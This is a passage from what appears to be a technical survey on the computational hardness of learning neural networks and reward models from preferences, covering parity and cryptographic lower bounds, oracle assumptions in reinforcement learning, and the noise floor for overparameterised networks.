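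People often run together three claims that rule out different things:

- Finding the exact best fit within a given architecture is NP-hard.
- Gradient descent fails on some functions that small networks can compute.
- Every polynomial-time method fails on some such functions, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

### Exact fitting

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) show in *Why ReLU?* that training deep networks of ReLU neurons, which replace negative results with zero, is NP-complete when each weight has a limited number of digits. The problem is to decide whether, for a given architecture and dataset, any setting of the weights brings the training loss down to a given threshold. A proposed setting can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding one would also give a fast method for solving every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Doron-Arad and Mossel credit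 much older work with showing that small and shallow networks are hard to train.

The difficulty is combinatorial. Each ReLU neuron splits the data into points where it is active and points where it outputs zero. If the split at every neuron and the signs of the output weights are fixed, the output is linear in what remains to be learned, and fitting is a convex problem. But a neuron can split 200 points in five dimensions in about 5 billion ways, so ten neurons have about $10^{97}$ combinations of splits. Because training is NP-hard, no algorithm can find the best combination in polynomial time for every dataset unless P = NP.

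If the weights can be any real numbers, the question is at least as hard. Even with one hidden layer, it is equivalent to deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A program can compute the exact gradient of a ReLU network in polynomial time, so the individual steps of gradient descent are not the obstacle.

These results assume nothing about the input distribution or label noise, because they allow the dataset that is hardest to fit. They concern only proper learning, so they are evidence against efficiently implementing the exact maximum-likelihood oracle that greedy sampling needs, or searching over a confidence set, but they have little bearing on an oracle that only has to predict well.

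### Gradient descent and parity functions

A parity function takes $n$ bits and outputs whether a particular subset of them contains an odd number of ones. The learner knows that the target is a parity function but not which subset it uses. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, recall Michael Kearns's theorem that no efficient method can learn parity functions from statistical queries. A statistical query returns the average, over the data distribution, of some function of an input and its label, to within a tolerance $\tau$.

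Gradient descent on a full dataset is a method of this type, because each coordinate of the gradient is an average over examples. If the network predicts $h(x)$ and the label is $y$, the gradient of the squared loss is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(h-y)\nabla h]$. The label affects only the term $\mathbb{E}[y\,\nabla h]$, which measures how strongly the label correlates with functions determined by the network's current weights.

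To see why these correlations reveal so little, write bits and labels as +1 and −1, so that the parity function for a subset $S$ is the product $\chi_S$ of the bits in $S$. On random bits, any two different parity functions have zero correlation. For any function $g$ with an average square of at most 1, it follows that

$$\sum_{S} \big(\mathbb{E}[\chi_S\, g]\big)^2 \le 1.$$

At most $1/\tau^2$ parity functions can therefore have a correlation with $g$ above $\tau$. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, so the query does not distinguish them. With 100 bits there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ parity functions. Averaging over a million examples gives a tolerance of roughly 0.001, so each query eliminates at most a million of them. Eliminating half would take about $6 \times 10^{23}$ queries.

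About 110 noiseless examples almost always determine the subset, and a program can find it quickly by solving linear equations modulo 2. Gradient descent fails because it uses only averages.

*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument from random bits, an unusual input distribution, to Gaussian inputs. Each network to be learned has one hidden layer and depends on $k$ of the $n$ input coordinates, with one neuron for each of the $2^k$ patterns of signs on them. The network adds or subtracts each neuron's output according to the product of that neuron's signs. Networks built on different sets of coordinates have exactly zero correlation. With 1,000 inputs and 1,024 neurons, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ such networks.

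When the labels are the target network's exact outputs, Goel and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the squared or logistic loss needs at least $n^{\Omega(\log m)}$ queries, where $m is the number of neurons in the target, unless the tolerance is correspondingly small. The exponent grows with $m$, so no fixed power of the problem's size is enough. The result rests on no unproven assumption, and it holds whatever network the developer trains, including an extremely wide one.

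The logistic loss on comparisons shares the weakness of the squared loss. For a predicted reward difference $h$ and a label $y$ of +1 or −1, its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sigma(h) - \frac{1+y}{2}\Big)\nabla h\Big],$$

and the label again appears only in a correlation.

Their result is stronger for random labels of +1 and −1. It covers every method based on statistical queries, including gradient descent with any loss that a program can compute in polynomial time. Beating random guessing, even by a margin that shrinks polynomially with $m$, takes more than polynomially many queries. The result requires the average label to be an odd function of the network's output, with values between −1 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, since the average label for a reward difference $\Delta$ is $2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$. The labels are then comparisons with a fixed reference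 response of reward zero. The all-zero input can be this reference because the added and subtracted neurons cancel there.

Numerical labels leave more room for other methods, which can query the square of a label or weight examples by their scores, as Higuchi and colleagues do. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) rules out all statistical-query methods for exact values too, if the target has two hidden layers. An earlier theorem had made this seem impossible by showing that a specially designed method can identify the right function with few queries if any two functions in the class differ almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues avoid the theorem by constructing networks that agree with each other on a substantial share of inputs.

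Stochastic gradient descent is not strictly a statistical-query method, because it uses individual examples. Goel and colleagues point out that it can, in principle, imitate any polynomial-time learner if someone designs the network and its starting weights for that purpose. An unconditional proof that it fails would therefore prove P ≠ NP. This difference from statistical-query methods matters less for ordinary training. Furman and colleagues cite a proof that the limits on those methods also apply to stochastic gradient descent with moderately large batches and limited numerical precision.

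### Cryptographic limits on every method

Solving linear equations identifies a parity function only if the labels are exact. Much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of solving linear equations with small errors. In one such problem, Learning with Rounding, the solver receives random vectors of integers. For each vector, the solver also receives its inner product with a secret vector, reduced modulo a fixed number and then rounded.

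Chen and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time method for learning two-hidden-layer networks from exact values on Gaussian inputs could be used to solve this cryptographic problem in slightly more than polynomial time. They start from a function of integers that is as hard to learn as the cryptographic problem is to solve, and build a network that computes it from Gaussian inputs. In the simplest case, where the original inputs are bits, the sign of each coordinate represents a bit. A ReLU network can only approximate the jump at zero with a steep ramp, so extra neurons detect when a coordinate falls on the ramp and suppress the output there. Anyone with labelled bit strings can attach random magnitudes to the bits and compute what the network would output. This produces Gaussian examples labelled by the network, so a method that learns the network from them also learns the original function.

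Letting the learner choose its inputs does not help either, at least for deeper networks. Chen and colleagues consider an efficient learner that can look up the network's exact output at any input. Under either of two standard cryptographic assumptions, this learner still can't predict general networks of some constant depth to within a small constant error. This matters for dueling bandits, where the learner decides what to compare.

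Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, reduce the depth to one hidden layer, but their labels include a small Gaussian error. Its variance can be the inverse of any polynomial in the dimension $d$. The hard targets have the form

$$f(x) = \phi(\gamma\, w \cdot x),$$

where $w$ is a hidden direction of length 1 and $\phi$ is a triangular wave that repeats every unit and stays between −1/4 and 1/4. The frequency $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt d$. For $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 20$, the reward goes through 20 full cycles as the input moves one standard deviation along $w$. A network of 402 neurons reproduces the wave exactly out to five standard deviations.

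This target gives a learner almost no signal for improving its guess at $w$. Even if the guess is off by only 1.5 degrees, the wave along the guessed direction has a correlation below 0.01 with the true reward. A random direction in 100 dimensions is usually off by more than 80 degrees.

Li and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can do noticeably better than predicting the average reward, unless a quantum computer can solve GapSVP in polynomial time. A lattice consists of all combinations of some given vectors with whole-number coefficients. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a given length or longer than it by a large factor, here a polynomial in the dimension. Cryptographers widely believe that this is hard even for quantum computers. According to Li and colleagues, the best known approach is still a 1982 algorithm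 whose factor is exponential in the dimension.

Quantum algorithms that are faster on certain structured lattices do not refute either assumption, because GapSVP covers all lattices and Learning with Rounding uses unstructured random vectors.

The table compares the conditions. Each result says that a method fails on some targets in the class, not on all of them.

| Result | Hidden layers in the target | Inputs | Labels | What fails | Assumption |
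|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | Any number, including one | Any dataset | Arbitrary | Finding the exact best fit | P ≠ NP |
| Goel and colleagues | One | Gaussian | Exact values | Gradient descent on squared or logistic loss | None |
| Goel and colleagues | One | Gaussian | Random, +1 or −1 | All statistical-query methods | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Two | Gaussian | Exact values | All statistical-query methods | None |
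| Chen and colleagues | Two | Gaussian | Exact values | All polynomial-time methods | Learning with Rounding is hard |
| Li and colleagues | One | Gaussian | Values with small Gaussian noise | All polynomial-time methods | GapSVP is hard for quantum computers |

The cryptographic results also apply to improper learning, unlike the NP-hardness results for exact fitting. If GapSVP is hard, no polynomial-time offline regression oracle can become accurate for every one-hidden-layer network after polynomially many examples. An online oracle would be at least as hard to build.

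The results are also limited in what they exclude. They describe how running time grows with the dimension, without giving a figure for a network of a particular size. The networks shown to be hard to learn must also grow with the dimension. For networks of any depth without offset terms, Chen and colleagues cite a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs when network size and accuracy are fixed.

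### Why comparisons are no easier

Most of these results concern numerical rewards, whereas a reward network learns from comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) remark in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that "preferences can always be reconstructed from reward signals". The following derivation, which is original and not a published theorem, uses this remark to extend the hardness results from rewards to comparisons.

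Suppose that someone has a method for learning from comparisons and wants to learn a reward function $f$ from exact values $f(u)$, where $u$ stands for a context and a response together. They can proceed as follows:

1. Pair up the inputs at random.
2. For each pair $(u, u')$, draw a label that favours $u$ with probability $\sigma(f(u) - f(u'))$.
3. Give the labelled pairs to the method, which returns a predicted win probability $\hat P(u,u')$ for any pair.
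4. Move any prediction outside the possible range to the nearest end of it, and convert the result into a reward difference with the logit function, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
5. For each new input $u$, average these differences over many inputs $u'$. This estimates $f(u)$ minus the average reward.
6. Estimate the average reward from the exact values, and add it back.

The labels are genuine Bradley–Terry data, so any guarantee the method has for comparisons applies. Assume that its predictions have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, differences lie between −2 and 2 and win probabilities between 0.119 and 0.881. Moving a prediction into this range can only bring it closer to the truth. Within the range, the slope of the logit function, $1/(p(1-p))$, never exceeds 9.53. The squared error of the reward differences is therefore at most

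$$9.53^2\, \varepsilon \approx 91\,\varepsilon.$$

Averaging over $u'$ cannot increase this error. The procedure learns $f$ with a squared error of at most $91\varepsilon$, apart from a small sampling error in the averages, which more data can reduce. For example, a typical error of 1 percentage point in the win probability gives a typical error of at most about 0.1 in the reward.

The factor of 91 depends on the range of the rewards, so the derivation needs hard networks with bounded outputs. The outputs of Li and colleagues' networks stay between −1/4 and 1/4, which reduces the factor to 18. But their hardness result concerns values with noise, so step 2 has to use noisy values. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, this shifts each win probability by less than $0.1 s^2$ on average. With $s = 0.0001$ and a million comparisons, the chance of any outcome of the whole procedure changes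 by at most about 0.001. The theorem holds for noise as small as any inverse polynomial, so the noise can always be small enough for the number of comparisons the method uses.

A variation gives a stronger conclusion. Li and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by other researchers, which shows that if GapSVP is hard, no efficient method can distinguish the wave's phase at each input, with a little noise added, from a random number unrelated to the input. Suppose someone computes rewards from these phases and draws comparisons from the rewards. If the phases are random numbers, every label is a fair coin toss given the two inputs, and no method can predict it better than chance. If the phases come from the hidden wave, a method that predicts the labels even slightly better than chance would distinguish those phases from random numbers. Multiplying the wave by four makes the rewards range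 from −1 to 1. A learner that knew the true rewards would then predict about 65% of the labels correctly, but no efficient method could be guaranteed to do noticeably better than 50%.

Wang and colleagues also consider the opposite direction, with an algorithm that asks for many labels on the same pair and inverts $\sigma$ to recover the reward difference. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, 10,000 independent labels give an error of about 0.04 or less. They conclude that learning from preferences needs little more data than learning from rewards. This conclusion doesn't cover running time, and their algorithm repeatedly checks whether all reward functions in a confidence set agree, which is a hard search for neural networks.

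### Whether hard targets are rare

The usual reply is that real reward functions don't look like these targets. Li and colleagues' wave needs a frequency that increases with the dimension, and it is hard to see why human approval would rise and fall twenty times along one hidden direction. Goel and colleagues note that existing methods succeed when the neurons' weight vectors are sufficiently different or the output weights are positive. The previous section covered other kinds of structure that make a target learnable.

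But human preferences may not be simple. If people prefer correct answers, the reward depends on whatever computation the question requires. For example, if a prompt asks whether a 64-bit string contains an odd number of ones, the better answer depends on the parity of all 64 bits. A pretrained language model may already be able to count the ones, in which case it does not have to learn the rule from labels. The hardness results do not cover that case, because they assume a learner that starts with no information about the target beyond its class.

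Furman and colleagues examine what distinguishes hard targets from easy ones in a model that contains both. They argue that simpler models cannot address this question. A deep linear network, which multiplies several matrices together, can compute only linear functions and so has no hard targets. A kernel method predicts by summing over its training examples, so a function that takes too many examples to learn also takes too many to evaluate. A parity function, by contrast, is easy to evaluate but hard to learn.

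Their model is the tree tensor network. Each node of a tree takes vectors from the nodes below it and passes a vector upwards. The node's output is linear in each input vector separately, but it can include products of entries from different vectors. If the vector (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1, a node can compute any logical operation on two bits. A tree can therefore compute any logical formula that uses each variable once. For example, a tree of $n-1$ nodes that each compute "exclusive or" gives the parity of $n$ bits. Because these networks can compute every parity function, Kearns's theorem applies to them as it does to ordinary neural networks.

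The main theorem of Furman and colleagues shows that if the network can represent such a target, every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point has zero loss. A minimum-norm point has the smallest sum of squared weights among all weight settings that compute the same function. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum at a minimum-norm point. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the minimum-norm property if the starting weights have it, and a penalty on the size of the weights drives training towards it exponentially fast.

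An example from Furman and colleagues shows why the condition matters. In a tree with three leaves, they construct a local minimum with a loss of 1/2 whose squared weights add up to 14, although other weights compute the same function with a sum of 8. Even from such points, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising, but the loss may stay constant for a long stretch at first.

The proof also shows where the difficulty lies. At a minimum-norm point with positive loss and zero slope, some connected part of the tree uses fewer dimensions than it has available. Let this part have $N$ nodes. If all $N$ nodes change by an amount proportional to $t$ in a coordinated way, the network's output changes by $t^N U$, where $U$ is a fixed pattern that reduces the error. If only some of them change, the output stays the same. The change in loss is

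$$-a\,t^N + b\,t^{2N},$$

with $a$ and $b$ positive. For small enough $t$ this is negative, so the point is not a local minimum. But if $N$ is large, the improvement is minute, and the loss is almost flat in every direction that leads down.

For parity, Furman and colleagues study the point where every entry of every node is 1/2. There, the network outputs 1/2 for both possible answers, much like a reward network that forecasts 50% for every comparison. They prove that moving the weights a small distance $\delta$ from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times $\delta^{n/2+1}$. With 32 bits and $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is $10^{-17}$ times the constant.

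Along an escape route where the loss falls as $s^k$, gradient descent moves at a speed proportional to $k s^{k-1}$. If the constants are 1 and it starts from $s = 0.1$, gradient descent takes about one unit of time to leave an ordinary saddle point, where $k = 2$, and about $4 \times 10^{12}$ units to leave one where $k = 17$.

The paper reports no training runs, and its only numerical experiment concerns how flat the parity saddle is. Furman and colleagues prove that the saddle's order is at least $n/2$ and conjecture that it is $n-2$, which they checked numerically for 4 and 8 bits. They also used language models to write computer-checked proofs of the main theorem and of a companion result, that a point with zero slope and positive loss always has unused capacity. They did not do the same for the parity bound or for the existence of paths that never go uphill.

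They suggest that the flat saddle may explain why parity is hard to learn, but they don't prove that gradient descent comes near it or stays there. Kearns's theorem is about finding an unknown subset of the bits, whereas the saddle occurs for one particular function, the parity of all the bits. They also acknowledge that the noise in stochastic gradient descent might help it escape the saddle.

A proof that a reward network's loss has no bad local minima would not be enough to show that gradient descent can serve as an oracle, because training can still be inefficient. A developer would also need a bound on how long training spends near flat saddles. On a plot of the training loss, a flat saddle and a minimum can look the same for a long time. In *WorldPM*, the loss fell suddenly after 12.6 million comparisons, as one would expect if training had left a flat saddle, although other explanations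 are possible.

The theorem does not apply to current reward networks. It requires the squared loss, but reward networks use the logistic loss. Furman and colleagues explain that losses other than the squared loss can create bad critical points even in a narrow two-layer linear network. Reward networks apply the same weights at many positions in a text, whereas each node in the tree has its own weights. The theorem also concerns the average loss over all possible inputs, not over a finite set of comparisons.

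Furman and colleagues also do not estimate how often hard targets occur. They take the practical success of deep learning as a sign that such targets are unrepresentative, and ask what the representative ones have in common. Their theorem shows that, at least for tree tensor networks, the answer cannot be the absence of bad local minima, because hard targets have none either.

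## The view that assuming a solver puts the hardness in its proper place

Defenders of oracles argue that assuming a solver adds no hardness if learning to make good decisions already requires solving the solver's problem. They make this argument in reply to the objection that, if no efficient method can learn neural networks in general, a theorem that assumes a solver for them may seem to assume away the whole difficulty.

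Rohatgi and Foster give online optimisation as the clearest case. In each round, a learner makes a choice before seeing that round's costs, and it tries to keep its total cost close to that of the best fixed choice. In 2005, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed how to do this with an oracle that finds the best choice when the costs are already known. They observed that this assumes essentially nothing extra, because an online learner must be able to solve the problem with known costs as a special case.

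Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, compare assuming a solver to cryptography, where researchers don't know which hardness assumptions are true but can still prove how they relate to one another. They add that attributing all the hardness to supervised learning fits practice badly, since supervised learning often works.

### Necessary, sufficient and minimal oracles

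An oracle is sufficient for a task if some algorithm that calls it performs the task efficiently. It is necessary if any efficient algorithm for the task would let us solve the oracle's problem efficiently. A minimal oracle is both sufficient and necessary, so implementing it is as hard as the task itself, up to polynomial factors.

Rohatgi and Foster look for minimal oracles in reinforcement learning, where an agent takes several actions in a row and each one affects what it sees next. In their main setting, the block Markov decision process, the agent sees rich observations such as images, but only a small number of hidden states matter. A decoder $\phi$ maps each observation to its hidden state. The agent knows a class of candidate decoders but not which one is correct. Its task is to explore by finding a short list of policies that includes, for every hidden state, a policy that reaches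 it with nearly the highest possible probability.

They consider two prediction problems as possible oracles:

- In **one-context regression**, each example is an observation $x$ with a label $y$ that equals 1 with probability $f(\phi(x))$ and 0 otherwise. The learner knows neither $f$ nor $\phi$, and has to predict this probability accurately for fresh observations.
- In **two-context regression**, each example has two observations, and the label equals 1 with probability $f(\phi(x_1), \phi(x_2))$.

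One-context regression is the kind of offline regression problem that FALCON+ relies on. Earlier work showed that it is necessary for exploration, but Golowich and colleagues showed that it is not sufficient. Rohatgi and Foster prove that two-context regression is both necessary and sufficient, under a mild condition on the class.

The proof of sufficiency is an algorithm that works forward one step at a time. Given policies that reach every state at step $h$, it collects pairs of consecutive observations and mixes in false pairs, whose second observation comes from a different episode. Two-context regression learns to tell the real pairs from the false ones. Observations with the same hidden state have the same correct prediction for any given preceding observation, so the algorithm can group observations without seeing the states. It then rewards the agent for reaching each group, which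 produces policies for step $h+1$.

The proof of necessity uses an exploration algorithm to solve two-context regression. Given an example $(x_1, x_2, y)$, it simulates a two-step environment. The agent sees $x_1$ and picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1. It then sees $x_2$ with probability $1-(a-y)^2$, and otherwise a blank observation. Suppose that, among examples with a certain pair of hidden states, $y$ is 1 in 80% and 0 in the rest. An agent that picks 0.8 avoids the blank 84% of the time, compared with 75% for an agent that picks 0.5 and 80% for one that picks 1. The policy that reaches a given second state most often therefore best predicts the labels of examples with that state. Exploration produces such a policy for every state, and one-context regression then learns which policy to use for a given $x_2$. The mild condition is that the class includes two states that the agent can always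 recognise, one of which serves as the blank.

The minimal oracle also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent can return to any earlier observation and try again from there, one-context regression is sufficient, and a version of it with noiseless labels is necessary.

Preference learning doesn't always need the stronger oracle for two-context regression, even though a comparison resembles a two-context example in that its label depends on two inputs. Suppose one response in each pair is a random draw from a fixed distribution for the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the other response's average label is its win rate against such draws. This win rate rises with the response's reward, so the response with the highest win rate also has the highest reward. Regression on single responses can estimate the win rate if the function class contains the win-rate function.

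### Oracles that ask for more than the task needs

The two regression oracles above only have to learn from labels that follow a function in the class, but many earlier theorems assume an optimisation oracle, which has to find the best fit to any dataset. This difference can determine whether an efficient program exists. Rohatgi and Foster show that one-context regression takes only polynomial time for linear threshold functions, which output 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. But Stefan Tiegel proved in 2023, under a lattice assumption, that no efficient method can compete with the best threshold function when the labels are arbitrary. An efficient exact optimiser would make this possible, so a theorem that assumes one for threshold functions relies on something that probably can't exist, even though the learning problem is easy.

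A proper oracle also does more than the task requires, since a policy only has to choose good actions and need not contain any member of the class. Proving that a proper oracle is necessary would require turning a reinforcement-learning algorithm into a proper learner, and Rohatgi and Foster therefore think such a proof is unlikely.

Greedy sampling assumes an exact maximum-likelihood oracle, which is excessive in both respects. If gradient descent fails to find the exact maximum, preference learning may still be feasible, because the theorem may assume more than the task needs.

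An algorithm that makes few oracle calls may still need a very accurate oracle. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures an algorithm's computational demands by how many times it calls a supervised-learning oracle and the strictest accuracy that any call requires. In the paper's setting, evaluating a given policy takes one call. The best known method for finding the optimal policy in a learned model takes $H$ calls for $H$ steps, but with $A$ actions the permitted error shrinks by a factor of at least $A^{2H}$. With ten steps and four actions, this factor is about a trillion. The paper's own algorithm avoids such planning and needs, in each iteration, one maximum-likelihood fit and at most $H(H-1)/2$ regressions, which is 45 for ten steps.

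Huang and colleagues point out that these are upper bounds from known methods, and that nobody has proved that planning needs such accurate calls. They describe supervised learning as one of the weakest oracle assumptions in use. But their definition requires the oracle to return a nearly optimal member of the class for any data distribution. The oracle must therefore be proper, and it must work even when no function in the class explains the labels. Tiegel's result suggests that even one of the 45 calls could be infeasible for threshold functions.

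### Hardness outside the oracle

An oracle can also leave out part of the task's hardness. Golowich and colleagues construct environments in which exploration is harder than one-context regression. In the simplest one, the hidden state is a single bit, and the environment has a secret string of bits. Each observation contains a random string and one more bit, which is the sum, modulo 2, of three things:

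- the number of positions where the random string and the secret both have a one;
- the hidden state;
- a noise bit that equals 1 with probability $1/2 - \delta$.

The observation also contains an encrypted copy of the hidden state, so that someone who knows the secret can decode it.

Suppose that $\delta = 0.01$ and that the labels in a regression problem reveal the hidden state. The learner can then subtract the state from the noisy bit, which leaves an equation about the secret that is correct 51% of the time. An exploring agent has no such labels. Its natural way to remove the hidden state is to add two observations from the same episode, after correcting for its own action. This also combines their errors, so the resulting equation is correct only 50.02% of the time. Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\delta$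 as the noise approaches a coin toss, and they prove that exploration then takes longer than regression. Their full theorem uses longer episodes and allows the agent to reach each state much less often than the best policy would.

They also prove a limit on algorithms that have a regression oracle. If sufficiently strong pseudorandom permutations exist, some environments still require more than polynomial time unless the oracle is implausibly accurate. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of hidden states, so the agent can't find two groups of observations to contrast and has no informative labels to give the oracle.

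Rohatgi and Foster give an even clearer example in a broader family of environments, where the decoders are linear threshold functions. Regression is easy in these environments, so an ordinary program can replace the oracle. Yet they prove, under a lattice assumption, that exploration remains infeasible even for an agent that can return to earlier observations, so all the hardness lies outside the oracle.

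These separations require more than one step. In a contextual bandit, which has only one step, random choices explore every action. Golowich and colleagues show that if regression predicts each action's reward with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, choosing the action with the highest prediction loses at most $2K\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on average, where $K$ is the number of actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, also treat contextual bandits as one-step reinforcement learning, and warn that with more steps, having a function class that contains the true function is often not enough to learn it.

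The contextual dueling bandit also has only one step, so it avoids the hardness of multi-step exploration. But the factor $K$ matters when the actions are written responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. An algorithm can't try them all or list their predicted rewards, so finding the best one is a separate search problem. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) assumes a separate "action optimization oracle" for large action spaces. For language models, a regression oracle therefore covers only part of the computation.

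### Does preference learning already contain regression?

In one-step problems with few actions, regression is sufficient, and Golowich and colleagues show that it is also necessary when rewards are numerical. They turn an example $(x, y)$ into a bandit problem whose actions are $K$ evenly spaced guesses between 0 and 1. A guess $a$ gets a reward of 1 with probability $1-(a-y)^2$. A policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best then predicts the label probability with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon + 1/K^2$.

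The following derivation gives a similar result for comparisons with only two actions, though it is original and not a published theorem. Let $f$ be an unknown reward function with values between 0 and 1. Add to each context a number $c$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and offer two actions, one with reward $f(x)$ and the other with reward exactly $c$. This is like finding out what a book is worth to someone by asking whether they would prefer the book or $c$ dollars, for many values of $c$.

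The best policy chooses $f$'s action whenever $f(x) > c$, which is true for a share $f(x)$ of the values of $c$. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the share of values at which a learned policy chooses $f$'s action, and let $w(x)$ be the share at which it chooses wrongly. Then $\hat f(x)$ differs from $f(x)$ by at most $w(x)$. Each wrong choice costs $|f(x) - c|$, so mistakes are cheapest when $c$ is close to $f(x)$. Even if all of them lie within $w/2$ of $f(x)$, they cost

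$$2\int_0^{w/2} u\,du = \frac{w^2}{4}.$$

If the policy's average regret is $\rho$, averaging over contexts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[w(x)^2\big] \le 4\rho.$$

A tighter bound holds because mistakes on opposite sides of $f(x)$ cancel in $\hat f(x)$. An error of $\Delta$ requires mistakes on one side that cover at least a share $\Delta$ of all the values, and these add at least $\Delta^2/2$ to the regret. The mean squared error is therefore at most $2\rho$, so an average regret of 0.005 guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1.

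Random thresholds are an old device. In *Sensitive Error Correcting Output Codes*, Langford and Beygelzimer train yes-or-no classifiers to judge whether a cost exceeds a threshold, then estimate the cost from the share of yes answers. Their proof contains the same calculation of the mistakes that incur the least loss. In *Estimating Class Membership Probabilities using Classifier Learners*, Langford and Zadrozny (2005) use classifiers to estimate probabilities.

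To apply the derivation, someone with regression data has to act as the annotator. If they know the exact value of $f(x)$ for each training input, they can draw a Bradley–Terry label in which $f$'s action wins with probability $\sigma(f(x) - c)$. If they have only a random label $y$, equal to 1 with probability $f(x)$ and 0 otherwise, they can't draw this label, because $\sigma$ is not linear. They can draw one for some linear preference models. For example, if $f$'s action should win with probability $(1 + f(x) - c)/2$, they can declare it the winner with probability $(1 + y - c)/2$, which is correct on average over $y$.

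An efficient algorithm with low decision regret on such problems is therefore also an efficient regression method, so the hardness results for predictions extend to decisions. If GapSVP is hard for quantum computers, always predicting the average reward is nearly the best an efficient method can guarantee in Li and colleagues' hard example. With the rewards shifted to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that compares $c$ with the average has an average regret of half the variance of the rewards, about 0.01. By the $2\rho$ bound, no efficient learner can guarantee noticeably less, whether or not it relies on an oracle.

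The argument assumes that contexts are independent draws, because only then does low average regret during a run imply that the policy from a randomly chosen round will do well on a fresh context. If the inputs $x$ can form any sequence, the derivation no longer gives a single predictor for fresh inputs. But if $c$ is random in every round, an algorithm with low regret on every sequence still gives a forecast $\hat f(x)$ in each round, and the expected total squared error of these forecasts is at most twice the expected total regret. This bound is a version of Assumption 2b, so the stronger regret guarantee implies a stronger kind of regression.

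The algorithm's guarantee must also cover the class extended by the known-value action. For neural networks this is a small extension, since a ReLU neuron outputs any positive input unchanged. Without the known-value action, making decisions can be much easier than regression. Suppose one response always has a reward between 0.6 and 1, the other always has one between 0 and 0.4, and no efficient method can learn how either reward varies within its range. Always choosing the first response gives zero regret, so a theorem that assumes a regression oracle for this problem adds hardness that the task doesn't have.

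Even when both conditions hold, converting in both directions loses a lot of accuracy. Suppose the oracle's prediction regret is 0.0001 per round, a typical error of 0.01. With two actions, MinMaxDB's theorem bounds the average decision regret by about 0.032. Converting this back into a prediction gives a mean squared error of up to 0.063, or a typical error of 0.25. Computational equivalence allows polynomial losses like this one, but they matter to a developer who pays for each comparison.

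Whether an oracle only relocates hardness therefore depends on the oracle and the task. In a one-step problem with few actions and a class that allows known-value actions, the hardness of an improper regression oracle is already part of the task. An exact maximiser or a search over a confidence set may add hardness that the task doesn't have. With several steps or a vast number of possible responses, a regression oracle can leave out much of the task's hardness.

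### A necessary oracle may still be unavailable

A proof that an oracle is necessary does not provide a program that implements it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes stochastic gradient descent for neural networks as "practical in many cases but without worst-case guarantees". It advises readers to treat bounds on the amount of data as targets and to assess separately whether the computation is feasible. *Interactive Machine Learning* assumes an online regression oracle but makes a similar concession about deep networks.

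The necessity of regression can even count against the defenders of oracles, because any proof that regression is infeasible for a class is then also a proof that the whole task is infeasible. For classes where regression is feasible, its necessity makes the assumption reasonable, but a developer still has to find a solver that satisfies it, and the regret bound depends on how well the trained reward network predicts the comparisons in its own run.

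## Whether the promise makes sense for networks that can fit every label

A large enough neural network can fit every label in its training data, even labels assigned at random. Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers until they reproduced such labels almost perfectly. For networks this flexible, two of the promises that theorems rely on are impossible to meet, even with unlimited computing time. No solver can have low prediction regret against the best function in hindsight, and no exact maximum-likelihood fit exists.

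### The noise floor

Let a comparison's label be $y = 1$ if the first response wins and $y = 0$ if it loses. If the first response wins with probability $p$ and the solver forecasts $q$ before seeing the label, the expected squared loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-q)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2 .$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the noise floor. Suppose every win probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4, which under the Bradley–Terry model means reward differences of at most 1.1. The floor is then at least 3/16 per comparison, or 1,875 over 10,000 comparisons. If every probability is 1/4 or 3/4, a perfect forecaster's total loss has a standard deviation of only about 22, so chance hardly changes it.

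Data from human annotators have a similar floor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF. Its annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which implies a floor of about 0.14 per comparison when labels are coded as 0 and 1.

If the class contains a network that fits every label exactly, the benchmark in Assumption 2a, the best function in hindsight, has zero loss. The prediction regret then equals the solver's entire loss, which is at least 1,875 after 10,000 comparisons and grows in proportion to their number. MinMaxDB's guarantee then never takes effect, because the theorem requires $T$ to be at least $4K$ times the regret, and with labels coded as +1 and −1 the regret is at least $0.75\,T$.

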